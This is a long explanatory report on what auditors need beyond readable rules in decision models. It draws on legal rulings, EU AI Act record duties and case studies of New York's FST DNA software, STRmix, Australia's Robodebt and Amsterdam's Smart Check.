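Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Random Forests*, measured fidelity directly. They compared 12 ways of turning a random forest into a simpler model, using 67 benchmark datasets and 11 simulated tasks. For each simpler model, they checked how closely it matched the forest's predictions and, separately, whether it relied on the same variables. No method was best at everything:

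- A method that turns the forest into a rule list had the best average rank for matching its predictions of categories on the benchmark datasets. On the simulated tasks with categories, methods of this size used between five and nine conditions.
- A method that picks the most typical tree from the forest came closest to its use of variables. But it was comparatively poor at matching predictions of numbers, and on one simulated task its tree had 671 splits.
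- A method that builds a new representative tree gave the smallest results, with two to five splits on the simulated tasks, but it generally didn't predict best.

In one simulated task, the answer depended on only two of 20 variables. The method that best matched the forest's predictions on that task did poorly at matching how the forest used the variables. Mairhöfer and colleagues conclude that matching a forest's predictions is not enough to explain it. ProPublica's formula for COMPAS had the same weakness.

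*Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (Perreault, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by building a neural network out of rules from the start. Its neurons calculate AND, OR and NOT, and each weight is the probability that an input is necessary for an AND or sufficient for an OR. Suppose an AND neuron for "green ball" gives "ball" a weight of 1 and "green" a weight of 0.9. Ignoring unobserved facts, its output for a red ball is 1 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.1, because there is a 10% chance that being green isn't necessary.

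The network learns its weights by gradual adjustment, as other neural networks do, and the method then simplifies the result into if-then rules. It learned the rules for winning tic-tac-toe from finished boards labeled by whether X had won. The trained model is both a neural network and a rule-based probabilistic model, so the two categories overlap.

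## What does an auditor need besides readable rules?

An auditor who has the full text of a rule list can work out what probability it should give for any person. She still has to find out whether a court or bank uses that list, whether its probabilities are right, and what people do with them. Most of the evidence for this lies outside the model, though readable rules make some of it easier to use.

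### Whether the documented model is the one in use

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy (*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, Court of Justice of the EU, 2025). The agency told CK that it had given certain facts about her equal weight, and the information it sent her indicated very good credit. The Vienna court handling her complaint saw clear signs that this information was false. Equal weighting is easy to understand, but that didn't help CK if the agency had calculated her real score another way.

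An auditor can check for such a mismatch by comparing digital fingerprints, short codes that change if anyone alters a single character of a file. This works equally well for a rule list and a neural network. She can also recalculate the scores of past cases. If 1,000 randomly chosen scores all match, the share of all past scores that don't match is probably below 0.3%.

Readable rules help the auditor explain a mismatch. If the only wrong scores in the reoffending example belong to people with exactly three prior arrests, the software probably uses "three or more" where the document has "more than three". She might find the same pattern in a neural network's scores, but she would have no written rule to compare it with.

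### Where the data and labels came from

Suppose the developer counted each person's prior arrests as of today instead of as of their release date. Anyone arrested again after release would have at least one extra arrest in their count, so the model would be predicting the new arrest partly from the new arrest itself. Developers call this data leakage. The rule would still read "more than three prior arrests" and would look very accurate on old records, but it would be less accurate in court, where the new arrest hasn't happened yet.

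The auditor can't detect a leak by reading the rules. To rule one out, she needs the date of every entry. The rule list shortens this work because she has to trace only two columns.

She also needs the exact definition of the outcome. Imagine that 100 people had more than three prior arrests, and that 20 of them moved abroad soon after release. Police rearrested 56 of the other 80. The rearrest rate is 70% if the developer excludes the 20 who moved, but 56% if the developer counts them as "no new arrest". Either rate could appear in the rule list with the same wording.

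### From a probability to a decision

A court that uses the list also needs a threshold for detention. If it detains anyone whose probability is above 0.50, it detains Adam (19 years old, five prior arrests) and releases Ben (19, one prior arrest). With a threshold of 0.15, it detains both. Because the list is readable, the auditor can see that its only outputs are 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, so thresholds of 0.30 and 0.60 lead to the same decisions.

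Some agencies instead select a fixed number of people because their staff can't handle more. If a support programme has 200 places and 300 people have a probability of 0.70, the list can't determine which 100 miss out. The auditor has to ask how the agency chooses among the 300.

She then has to check calibration, which means that events happen about as often as the model predicts. A rule can be calibrated overall but wrong for every group. Suppose 1,000 people match the first rule and police arrest 700 of them again, matching the predicted 70%. Those 700 could be 450 of 600 people in one group (75%) and 250 of 400 in the other (62.5%).

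Even perfect calibration in each group doesn't make the error rates equal. The next example has 1,000 people in each group, all aged 21 or over. The list's probabilities are exactly right for both groups, and the court flags anyone whose probability is above 0.50.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged (more than three arrests) | 300 | 100 |
| Flagged people arrested again | 210 | 70 |
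| Other people arrested again | 70 of 700 | 90 of 900 |
| Share flagged among those not arrested again | 90 of 720 (12.5%) | 30 of 840 (3.6%) |
| Share missed among those arrested again | 70 of 280 (25%) | 90 of 160 (56%) |

People who stay out of trouble are about three and a half times as likely to be flagged if they belong to the first group. If a vendor claims that the model treats the groups equally, the auditor first has to find out which of these measures the vendor means. She also needs to know who belongs to which group, and a rule list that uses only age and arrests doesn't include that.

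Finally, judges may overrule the list. If they release 30% of the flagged people in one group and 10% in the other, they create a gap that nobody could find by studying the model. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary system logs miss many serious failures of this kind, because they record inputs, outputs and errors but not how people divided the work or exercised oversight. An auditor needs to know who may override a score, how often they do so and what reasons they give.

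### Replaying a past decision

To reconstruct Adam's case, the auditor needs his data as they stood that day, the version of the list, the threshold, the output and the final decision. Suppose a court later removed two of his five arrests from the record. If she applied the list to today's record and his age at the time, she would get 0.20 instead of 0.70 and might wrongly conclude that the software had failed. With the original inputs, she can work out the 0.70 in her head.

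Readable rules also make versions easy to compare. If the developer changed "more than three arrests" to "more than two arrests", the auditor can see that this affects only people with exactly three arrests. Retraining a neural network can change nearly all its weights, so she would have to run the old and new versions on the same cases to see what had changed.

The developer of a probabilistic program also has to log the seed, the number that starts the random number generator. Many of these programs estimate an answer by running a random simulation many times, so the estimate depends on the seed. With 10,000 runs, a true probability of 0.70 would usually come out between 0.69 and 0.71, which could change the decision for someone close to the threshold.

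The log should also cover any step that prepares the inputs. For example, a language model might read Adam's police file and fill in the number of arrests. *NormCode* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for such workflows. Each step receives only the inputs that the plan passes to it, and the system stores every intermediate result. An auditor could see which pages the language model received and what number it returned, but not why it returned that number. Guan and colleagues demonstrated the design on addition problems and on the language's own compiler, which are much more orderly than police files.

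### Independence and access

The person who chooses the test cases can decide the result. If the software misreads 5% of files, a random sample of 100 will include at least one misread file more than 99% of the time, but a vendor could easily pick 100 files that the software reads correctly. The auditor therefore needs to draw her own sample. She also needs freedom to report what she finds, and payment that doesn't depend on a favourable result.

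What she can check depends on how much access she has. For the reoffending list, the main levels are:

| Access | What she can check | What she still can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations of single decisions | Whether the facts about one person are right | Most of the model |
| As many test cases as she likes | The rules of a short list, by trial and error | Whether the court uses the system she tested |
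| The full list | Every condition and every combination of conditions | Whether the court's software follows it |
| The list and the decision logs | Whether past scores and decisions followed it | Whether the predictions came true |
| All of these, plus training data and later outcomes | Leakage, calibration and error rates | Why judges overrode it, unless they recorded their reasons |

Readable rules matter most to an auditor at the second and third levels, where she can learn everything about a short rule list but not about a large neural network. At the last two levels, she needs the same records for both kinds of model.

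### Readable models that stay private

Owners often have a commercial reason to restrict access to their models. A lender whose model consists of a few rules could lose its advantage once a competitor read them. Rudin earlier proposed paying developers a lump sum and publishing the model. Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025), in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, look instead for a way to keep the model private. They worry that lenders who can't protect a readable model will keep using black boxes with unreliable explanations.

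Their method applies to rule sets in which matching any one rule leads to a refusal. Suppose a bank refuses everyone with an income below $5,000 under one such rule. The bank could tell a young applicant that it refused her because her income is below $5,000 and she is 20 or younger. The bank does refuse everyone who fits that description, so the statement is true. But a competitor who reads it doesn't learn that a low income is enough on its own.

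Zhong and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it contains every condition of a rule that the applicant matched, even if it also contains other conditions. They allow the extra conditions because the bank could split its income rule into one for people aged 20 or under and one for everyone else without changing any decisions. The explanation, with its extra condition, would then be a complete rule.

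The method works in these steps:

1. It finds a rule that the applicant matched.
2. It lists other facts that are true of her.
3. It adds a small number of those facts, up to three in the main experiments, chosen so that as few people as possible in the bank's records fit the whole explanation.
4. If an earlier explanation already fits a new applicant, it reuses that one, so the bank reveals nothing new.

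Zhong and colleagues tested this on three credit datasets. Each simulated attacker could submit 2,000 made-up applicants and then train a copy of the model. The padded explanations covered fewer of the refused applicants than the real rules did. On two of the datasets, attackers given padded explanations usually made less accurate copies than attackers given the real rules, and sometimes did hardly better than attackers given no explanations. The benefit was less clear on the third. Zhong and colleagues accept that an attacker with enough queries will eventually copy the model.

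They also compared their explanations with those of LIME, a popular post-hoc method. Of the applicants the model would approve, about 20%, 16% and 3% in the three datasets fitted one of LIME's explanations for a refusal. None fitted an explanation from the new method.

An outsider can prove such an explanation false by finding someone who fits every condition but got the loan from the same model. An applicant can also correct any errors in the facts about her. But neither of them can tell which conditions mattered. If a court flags people above 0.50, "more than three prior arrests and under 21" is a faithful explanation of Adam's flag by this definition, even though his age made no difference. An abductive explanation would leave his age out.

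The low-income applicant has the same problem. She might wait until she turns 21, apply again and be refused again, or she might wrongly accuse the bank of age discrimination. Here the bank adds redundant conditions to its explanations on purpose, whereas Izza and colleagues worried about ones that get in by accident. An auditor of the whole model would still need to see the real rules, perhaps under a duty of confidentiality.

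### The right to an explanation in Europe

The Austrian case also shows the difference between explaining a decision and proving the explanation true. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a fully automated decision significantly affects them. The Vienna court asked an expert what CK should receive, and the expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert said she should also get a list of scores the agency had produced with the same calculation in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information.

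According to the Court of Justice, even a company with a complicated model has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a way that lets the person understand which of her data it used. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step doesn't meet this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that a national court might accept a statement of how much different data would have changed the result.

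A three-line rule list would probably pass this test, since it is already as short and plain as most explanations of it would be, but a list of 300 rules probably wouldn't. Zhong and colleagues' padded explanations might also fail, because a person can't tell from them which change would have altered the decision.

The Court also ruled that EU law doesn't allow a blanket exception for trade secrets, such as the Austrian rule that generally denied people access to information that would reveal one. The company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. This gives an independent examiner a way to read a private model without publishing it.

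### Records under the EU AI Act

The GDPR right serves the person the decision affects. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, sets duties closer to an auditor's needs, including technical documentation and automatic logs for "high-risk" systems. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July 2026. The amending regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of laws, sets 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The stand-alone systems include those for credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review.

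Systems in use before the deadline are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private lender that never significantly changes an old model's design may therefore never have to comply. An auditor would need the version history just to find out whether the duties apply.

The logging duty is fairly loose. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, logs must record events relevant to identifying risks and monitoring the system. The law sets a specific minimum only for certain biometric systems, which must record, for example, when someone used them and who verified the results. Logs for credit or reoffending models could therefore comply and still lack something the auditor needs to replay a decision.

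Providers must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* gives a minimum of six months. The reoffending list predicts arrests over two years, so if a vendor deleted its logs after six months, nobody could compare the original scores with the outcomes. A vendor would find it hard to argue that six months suits the list's purpose, but the law doesn't state a longer period.

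The amendment on EUR-Lex also affects who can obtain evidence. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights may request the documentation they need through the authority that supervises the market, but the provision doesn't give defence lawyers or researchers this power. In exceptional cases, developers may use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect bias. They need such data to calculate error rates by group. One condition is that no other party may have access to the data. Read literally, this would exclude an outside auditor, who would have to rely on the company's figures or identify people's groups in some other way.

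Article 86 of the AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation, which also covers decisions that a person makes with the help of a high-risk system. CK's right applies to fully automated decisions. agentliability-eu.pages.dev's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for companies that use AI, gives 2 August 2026 as the date the Article 86 right starts. The amended timetable doesn't mention Article 86, but it delays the rules that define high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before then.

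### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The US has no direct equivalent of the AI Act, but its Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people to specific reasons when a lender refuses them credit. In 2022, Rohit Chopra, then director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, said this right applies equally when a lender uses an algorithm it doesn't understand. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the reasons must match what the model actually did, which would rule out most post-hoc explanations.

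A readable model makes it easy to give a true reason, but the reason may be incomplete. The bank's letter to Carla could truthfully name her short credit history and bad past trade but omit her recent delinquency, even though that alone was enough for a refusal. An auditor who collected many such letters would learn only about the people the bank refused, so she couldn't calculate error rates or compare groups.

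### What a published audit catalogue covers

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) provides a catalogue for developers and auditors, most of whom work with systems that learn from data. It covers six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. For each one, the auditor first assesses how much protection the application needs, then analyses the risks, sets criteria and examines the measures the developer has taken.

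The catalogue lists auditability as one of four risk areas within transparency, separate from transparency for users and for experts, so a model that experts can read doesn't automatically count as auditable. The catalogue groups the measures under data, the AI component, the system around that component, and operation. Readable rules fall under the AI component, while the arrest records, the clerk's data entry form and the judge's power to override fall under the other three headings.

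Poretschkin and colleagues also stress that the criteria depend on the use. An auditor would apply different criteria to a system that reads job applications than to one that inspects car bodies, even if both used rule lists of the same length. The catalogue mainly covers the application, so we still need to ask who pays the auditor and who chooses her sample.

### Testing outcomes instead of reading rules

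An auditor with little time might reasonably skip the rules and test what happens to people. Adam wants to know whether 0.70 is right and whether the court treats people like him fairly, and answering either question requires data on outcomes. The same tests work for every kind of model, can include the effect of judges' overrides, and don't depend on a reader noticing the relevant line in the rules. Goyal and colleagues found that extra queries improved estimates of group gaps more than access to a model's inner layers did, which also supports this approach.

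An auditor can't check many predictions against outcomes, because the decisions prevent those outcomes from occurring. A bank doesn't find out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid their loans. If a court detained everyone with a probability of 0.70, it would soon have no recent evidence on whether that figure was right. The auditor could test only the probabilities of 0.20 and 0.10, which apply to people the court released. The asthma rule would have passed an outcome test because the hospitals' treatment had already changed the outcomes.

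Outcome tests are also slow and miss rare cases. Nobody can check a two-year prediction until two years have passed, but an auditor can read the rule list before the court uses it. If a faulty rule applies to one person in 5,000, a sample of 10,000 will contain about two such people, which is too few to estimate the rule's error rate, but an auditor could notice the rule by reading the list.

An auditor who doubts a rule still needs evidence that it is wrong, and reading the rule can show her where to look. For example, a lender could approve a small random sample of the applicants who match the rule and see how many repay.

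## What happened when systems with readable logic were examined?

Examiners have left detailed public records of three systems: software that interprets mixed DNA for criminal trials, an Australian rule for calculating welfare debts, and Amsterdam's model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. People wrote the logic of the first two by hand, and Amsterdam chose its type of model because people could read it.

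### New York's DNA software

Several people may leave DNA on the same gun. To work out whose it is, laboratories examine about 15 places on the chromosomes, each called a locus. A person has two variants, or alleles, at each locus, one from each parent, so DNA from three people can show up to six. Some alleles may fail to appear in the results, and stray fragments may add others. Programs that handle these mixtures calculate a likelihood ratio:

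LR = P(DNA results if the defendant contributed) / P(DNA results if an unknown person contributed instead).

The evidence counts against the defendant if the ratio is above 1 and in the defendant's favour if it is below 1. The Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), which New York City's crime laboratory developed in 2010, calculates a ratio for each locus and multiplies the ratios. It repeats this for four population groups and reports the lowest result. The laboratory described a ratio between 10 and 100 as "moderate" support for the prosecution's account, and one above 1,000 as "very strong".

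One locus can change the conclusion. Suppose 14 loci give a combined ratio of 50, but the fifteenth gives 0.01 because the defendant's alleles there are missing from the sample. Including the fifteenth lowers the overall ratio from 50 to 0.5, which slightly favours the defendant.

The laboratory began using FST in April 2011. For years it refused to let defence experts see the code or run the program, even under a confidentiality order, according to Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues in *The Right To Confront Your Accusers*. A state commission had approved FST after a validation study in which the laboratory tested it on 439 mixtures from known contributors. The defence obtained the study's data on paper in 2012, after a legal dispute. Defence lawyers then wrote their own version of FST and ran it on those data, as they recount in an article for CSAFE, a US centre for forensic statistics.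 The two programs' results often matched, but when they differed, the lawyers couldn't tell which program was wrong.

In 2016, federal judge Valerie Caproni ordered the laboratory to give the code to the defence in a case about two guns. FST had calculated a ratio of 156 for one gun and 66 million for the other, according to ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence*. The defence's expert, Nathaniel Adams, found a function that contradicted the laboratory's published method and sworn testimony. The function ignores a locus if the alleles found there make up at least 97% of all alleles in any of the four population groups. A match at such a locus is weak evidence because nearly everyone's alleles are present, but a mismatch can be strong evidence, as in the example above.

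The laboratory had added the function soon after FST's launch, when it discovered a problem with the program's mathematics, took FST offline and rewrote part of the code. ProPublica reports that the laboratory then did a "performance check" but didn't repeat the full validation study or tell the state commission. The version used in court was therefore not the one the commission had approved. The laboratory later said it had no duty to report the change because the methodology was the same.

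To measure the effect, Matthews and colleagues ran FST with the function switched on and off. The function dropped data from 104 of the 439 validation mixtures (23.7%). They then compared 40 of the affected mixtures with 700 people who had not contributed to them, for a total of 28,000 comparisons. Twenty-three comparisons wrongly pointed towards one of these people with the function on, and 23 did with it off. The errors were weaker with the function off, when five reached at least "moderate" support, compared with nine when it was on.

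The function therefore rarely changed the result for an innocent person. But the laboratory used FST in about 1,350 cases, and no defendant could find out whether it had dropped evidence in their case. Matthews and colleagues found no sign that the laboratory meant to harm defendants. The laboratory continued to defend FST after replacing it with another program.

Once Adams had the code, the function was easy to understand because it is an if-then rule with one threshold, and a comment above it describes what it does. Before that, outsiders had misunderstood FST's method, despite its being readable, because the published description left the rule out. The lawyers' own version had shown that something differed, but they needed the code to find out what.

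### Coding errors in STRmix

New York replaced FST with STRmix, a program from New Zealand and Australia. STRmix generates a very large number of possible combinations of DNA profiles and gives more weight to those that explain the sample well. STRmix's *Summary of miscodes*, which its developers last updated in May 2024, lists fifteen coding faults that affected the likelihood ratio.

One fault was in how early versions calculated the random seed, which was by multiplying the day, hour, minute and second. Between midnight and 1 a.m., the hour is 0, so the product was always 0 and every calculation started from the same seed. Another fault occurred when a count passed 2,147,483,647, the largest value the program could store for it. The program usually stopped with an error message, but sometimes it finished and could give a true contributor a ratio below 1. The developers fixed this fault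 in one series of versions but accidentally reintroduced it in later ones.

An expert could have read a complete mathematical description of STRmix, agreed with every equation, and missed both faults, because neither is part of the probabilistic model.

Reading the code doesn't seem to have exposed the faults either. According to STRmix (2021), a statement by the program's own developers, users or developers noticed three of the 14 faults then known because the program gave unusual results. They found the other 11 by calculating intermediate results separately and comparing them with the program's. STRmix (2021) also reports that independent experts had inspected the code three times and found no fault that affected its performance, although some were present. Adams, who had also inspected STRmix, testified that he had learned important things from the code that he couldn't have learned elsewhere,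 but a confidentiality agreement limited what he could say.

Taylor, Bright and Buckleton, three of STRmix's developers, argue in *A "Source" of Error* (2017) that subtle errors are nearly impossible to spot by reading code. They consider it more important for an examiner to see the output of every step of a calculation. They agree that code should be open to scrutiny, and they offer defence experts access to STRmix's code under a confidentiality agreement.

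The best-known fault was discovered in 2014, when Queensland's health department asked about a case. Lawyers have since cited it as an error that affected 60 criminal cases. STRmix's developers reply that only some of the 60 results changed, that the changes were minor, and that the laboratory corrected its statements before any of the cases reached court. The laboratory reissued 24 statements, some with the same ratio as before, because Australian laboratories report anything above 100 billion as 100 billion.

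This fault also shows a weakness in the developers' preferred method, the validation study, which can cover hundreds of mixtures and still miss a rare combination. The developers say in their summary that the fault occurred only in an unusual set of circumstances, which they had thought unlikely and had not specifically tested.

### Whether the defence should see the code

US courts have disagreed about what a defendant needs. In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey ruled that defendants may see the source code of TrueAllele, another commercial program for DNA mixtures, under a protective order if they show a particular need for it. The court cited FST and STRmix as programs whose errors came to light after courts allowed access to their code. This is true of FST, but STRmix's developers say that laboratory staff found the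 Queensland fault while using the program.

Later rulings have put more weight on testing. In *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro*, Lemieux (2025) accepted STRmix after twelve days of testimony and argument. The defence's computer scientists had said a comprehensive review of the software was essential, but none of them had completed one for the case.

A federal appeals court went further in a case about a gun, where TrueAllele had calculated a ratio of 11.5 trillion. The opinion by Bove (2026) in *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson* holds that the defence didn't need the source code to challenge the program's reliability. The defence already had the algorithm, a log of changes to the code, a computer running TrueAllele and about 27,000 DNA profiles to test it with. The prosecution pointed to 42 validation studies, and five other programs gave ratios similar to TrueAllele's.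 Forensic Magazine's *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable*, which presents the developer's view, stresses that the defence ran no tests of its own.

The court was deciding whether the evidence was reliable enough to use at trial, which is a lower standard than correctness. A defence team with the same materials for FST might have detected the hidden function by running the program. A change log would have helped only if the laboratory had recorded the change properly.

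The size of a ratio is also hard to check in validation studies. Matthews and colleagues note that experts generally don't recognise a single correct ratio, even when they know who contributed to the mixture. A study can show that a program seldom implicates innocent people, but not that a ratio of 156 should have been 90. Agreement between several programs gives some reassurance, unless the programs share a mistaken assumption.

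Some of a program's assumptions come from its user. Criminal Legal News' *Probabilistic Genotyping Trial* describes a California case in which STRmix calculated that it was 540 million times more likely than not that Francisco Ortiz was one of five people whose DNA was on a gun. An analyst had estimated that there were five people and entered that number. An examiner could read every line of the code and find nothing wrong, even if six people had touched the gun.

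### Robodebt

Robodebt was much simpler than any DNA program and used no probabilities. The Australian government began the scheme in 2015 to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits dating back to the 2010–11 financial year. It took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year, and compared the result with what the person had reported while receiving benefits. If the average was higher, the scheme treated the difference as undeclared income and calculated a debt.

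Mia, an invented student, works for the first half of the tax year and earns $2,000 a fortnight, or $26,000 in total. She then studies for the other 13 fortnights, claims a benefit and correctly reports no income. Averaging her earnings over the year gives $1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have failed to report $13,000 while on the benefit. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income, the scheme bills her for $6,500 that she doesn't owe.

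In an article for Austaxpolicy, the social policy researcher Peter Whiteford explains that the method assumed steady earnings all year. Steady earnings are unlikely for people with irregular hours, and particularly for students, because Australia's tax year and academic year start at different times. Whiteford later analysed government data on benefit recipients for the public inquiry into the scheme, and found that very few had stable incomes.

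Government officials were the first to examine the rule, before the scheme began. The social services department warned in January and February 2015 that the scheme would need a change in the law, according to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine. Scott Morrison, the responsible minister, signed a document that mentioned the law might have to change. But the proposal that went to the cabinet didn't disclose that the scheme would use averaging to determine debts, and the later inquiry found the proposal misleading.

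People outside the government also found the fault. Whiteford warned about averaging in 2017, but recalls in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* thinking that officials couldn't possibly have done it. Tribunals rejected averaging in many individual cases, and oversight agencies held several inquiries. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* recounts that the scheme continued anyway. It ended only after the Federal Court found it unlawful in late 2019.

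The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry with legal powers to obtain evidence, had far more access than any earlier examiner. The government gave it over 958,000 documents, and it heard 115 witnesses over 303 hours (Tasmanian Times, *Report*, 2023). It concluded that averaging, as the scheme used it, was inaccurate and unlawful, and made 57 recommendations. Its report also strongly criticised the office of the Commonwealth Ombudsman, which is supposed to investigate such failures (barnoldlaw, *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 2023).

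Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that the scheme raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The New Daily (2023) reports that it collected more than $750 million from 381,000 people. The government agreed to a $1.2 billion settlement in 2020.

Readable logic helped people find this fault. Without seeing the code, anyone who knew the rule and had worked irregular hours could show by hand that it produced false debts, and a lawyer could compare it with the law. But the scheme still ran for more than four years, because the people who understood the fault had to rely on others to stop it, and those others didn't act. The rule's simplicity also did little to help cabinet members whose papers didn't mention the rule.

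### Smart Check in Amsterdam

Amsterdam built Smart Check to identify welfare applications that deserved an investigation. Investigators could demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes, so being wrongly flagged could be very stressful. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a higher share of the cases it investigated, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups.

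Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, one of the additive models from the accuracy benchmarks, rather than a rule list. It had 15 inputs, each with its own curve, and the city flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The inputs didn't include gender, nationality or ethnic background, although the designers knew that some of the inputs might be correlated with these traits. According to the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, the model made it possible to explain which data had led to a flag.

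The city trained the model on past investigations. More than half of these records were labeled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. This can badly distort the scores. Suppose a score of 0.56 is correct for an applicant when half of all applications deserve investigation. The odds are 0.56/0.44, or about 1.27. If only 7% deserve it and nothing else changes, the odds fall to 1.27 × 0.07/0.93, or about 0.10, a probability of about 9%. A reader could understand all 15 curves without noticing this problem, because it comes from the mix of cases in the training data.

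The city first examined the model by running Smart Check on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and having experts reinvestigate the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. It also brought in academics and consultants. A council of welfare recipients sharply criticised the project, but the city went ahead.

Journalists then examined Smart Check themselves, as described in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. They asked for the code and documents in 2023, and the city agreed immediately. Similar requests elsewhere had taken more than a year. Rotterdam told them it had never tested whether its model flagged vulnerable groups too often. The Pulitzer Center adds that Amsterdam disclosed several versions of Smart Check.

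Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists designed tests for the city to run and received the numbers of correct and incorrect flags in each group. They had to trust these numbers but saw no sign of manipulation. When the city repeated parts of its own earlier analysis, it couldn't reproduce all the results exactly.

The figures for the original model show why one measure of fairness wasn't enough:

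| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share wrongly flagged, out of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged, out of those who didn't deserve investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

On three measures, the model treated non-Dutch applicants worse. But it was more likely to be wrong when it flagged a Dutch applicant than when it flagged a non-Dutch one. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch ones deserved investigation, and this difference makes the measures conflict. These percentages are uncertain because they depend on people's judgement of each application. The city admitted that its labels were open to interpretation, and past caseworkers may have been biased.

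The city chose to equalise the proportion of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, so that no group would face a disproportionate number of needless investigations. By this measure, applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. To correct this, the city retrained the model, giving more weight to the records of Western applicants who had deserved investigation and non-Western applicants who hadn't, and less weight to the rest.

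This nearly closed the gap, but Dutch and non-Dutch applicants now differed more in the share of flags that were wrong. The difference between full-time parents and other applicants also grew, although the city hadn't meant to change it.

From June to August 2023, the city used the corrected model on all new applications. In this pilot, women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. Dutch applicants were now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones, the reverse of the original bias. Investigations increased, but they were hardly more likely to find a problem than those started by caseworkers. Because the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' selection, the city couldn't compare the two on the same applications. The city dropped Smart Check in November 2023.

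Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low, which the city could easily have fixed, but finds the reversal of the bias harder to explain. The evidence for both problems came from counting right and wrong flags in each group, which examiners could have done in the same way for a neural network. The readable curves did little to expose either problem, and the city's willingness to test the model, share the results and stop using it made more difference.

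### Where each fault could be seen

| Fault | Where examiners could find it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| FST ignored some DNA data | In the code. Tests from outside had shown only a mismatch | The laboratory replaced FST but defended it |
| STRmix had coding errors | Mostly in separate calculations of intermediate results | The developers corrected the errors and published a list |
| Robodebt assumed steady incomes | In the rule, with some knowledge of the law and of irregular work | Officials kept using the rule until a court found the scheme unlawful |
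| Smart Check learned from an unusual mix of cases | In the training data | The model flagged too many people in the pilot |
| Smart Check made more errors for some groups | In outcomes for each group | The city retrained the model, then dropped it |

Robodebt's fault was the only one that, like the asthma rule, someone with outside knowledge could find by reading the logic. It also lasted the longest after people pointed it out. Examiners of FST took longer to learn what was wrong, but mainly because the laboratory kept the code secret.

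In each case, the result also depended on who had the power to act. Defence lawyers suspected a problem with FST for years but needed a judge's order to identify it. Whiteford and the tribunals could say that averaging was wrong but couldn't end Robodebt. Amsterdam's officials had the evidence and the authority to stop Smart Check, and they did so within months of the pilot.

Three cases can't show how often readable logic helps. FST and Robodebt became well known because they went wrong, and Smart Check became well known because a city was unusually open. If an examiner corrected a readable model before anyone used it, there would probably be no inquiry report or court ruling about it. No one ran a black-box model alongside these systems, so we don't know whether its faults would have taken longer to find.

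The claims about readability are strongest for short rule lists with probabilities, and none of these three systems was one. The DNA programs are probabilistic but long and complicated, Robodebt's rule was short but had no probabilities, and Smart Check used curves.

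## Which tests would show that a model is interpretable or auditable?

Nobody audited a black box alongside FST, Robodebt or Smart Check, but researchers can build that comparison into an experiment. Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations of interpretability into three levels:

- Experts do the real task. Doctors might diagnose patients with a model's help while researchers measure whether they make fewer mistakes.
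- Other people do a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output. This is cheaper, so researchers can recruit more participants.
- No people take part. Researchers measure something about the model, such as its number of rules, as a proxy for how well people would understand it.

Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend proxies mainly for kinds of model that experiments with people have already shown to be interpretable. At the first level, they suggest comparing a model's explanations against a demanding baseline, which is how well an explanation written by a person helps someone else do the same task.

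Even with a realistic task, a test of auditability needs to measure whether people catch the model's mistakes. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), specialists checked an AI's markings on sleep recordings. They rated the markings easier to validate when the AI explained them (8.8 on average, compared with 7.8), but these ratings don't show whether they caught more of its mistakes. One participant said the work went faster because you could rely on the AI to have marked everything important. That reliance could lead a specialist to overlook something the AI had missed.

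### What counting rules leaves out

The usual proxies are the number of rules and the number of conditions in each. Murali Krishnan and Hougen (2026), in *SR4-Fit*, combine these with stability in a Rule Understandability Score:

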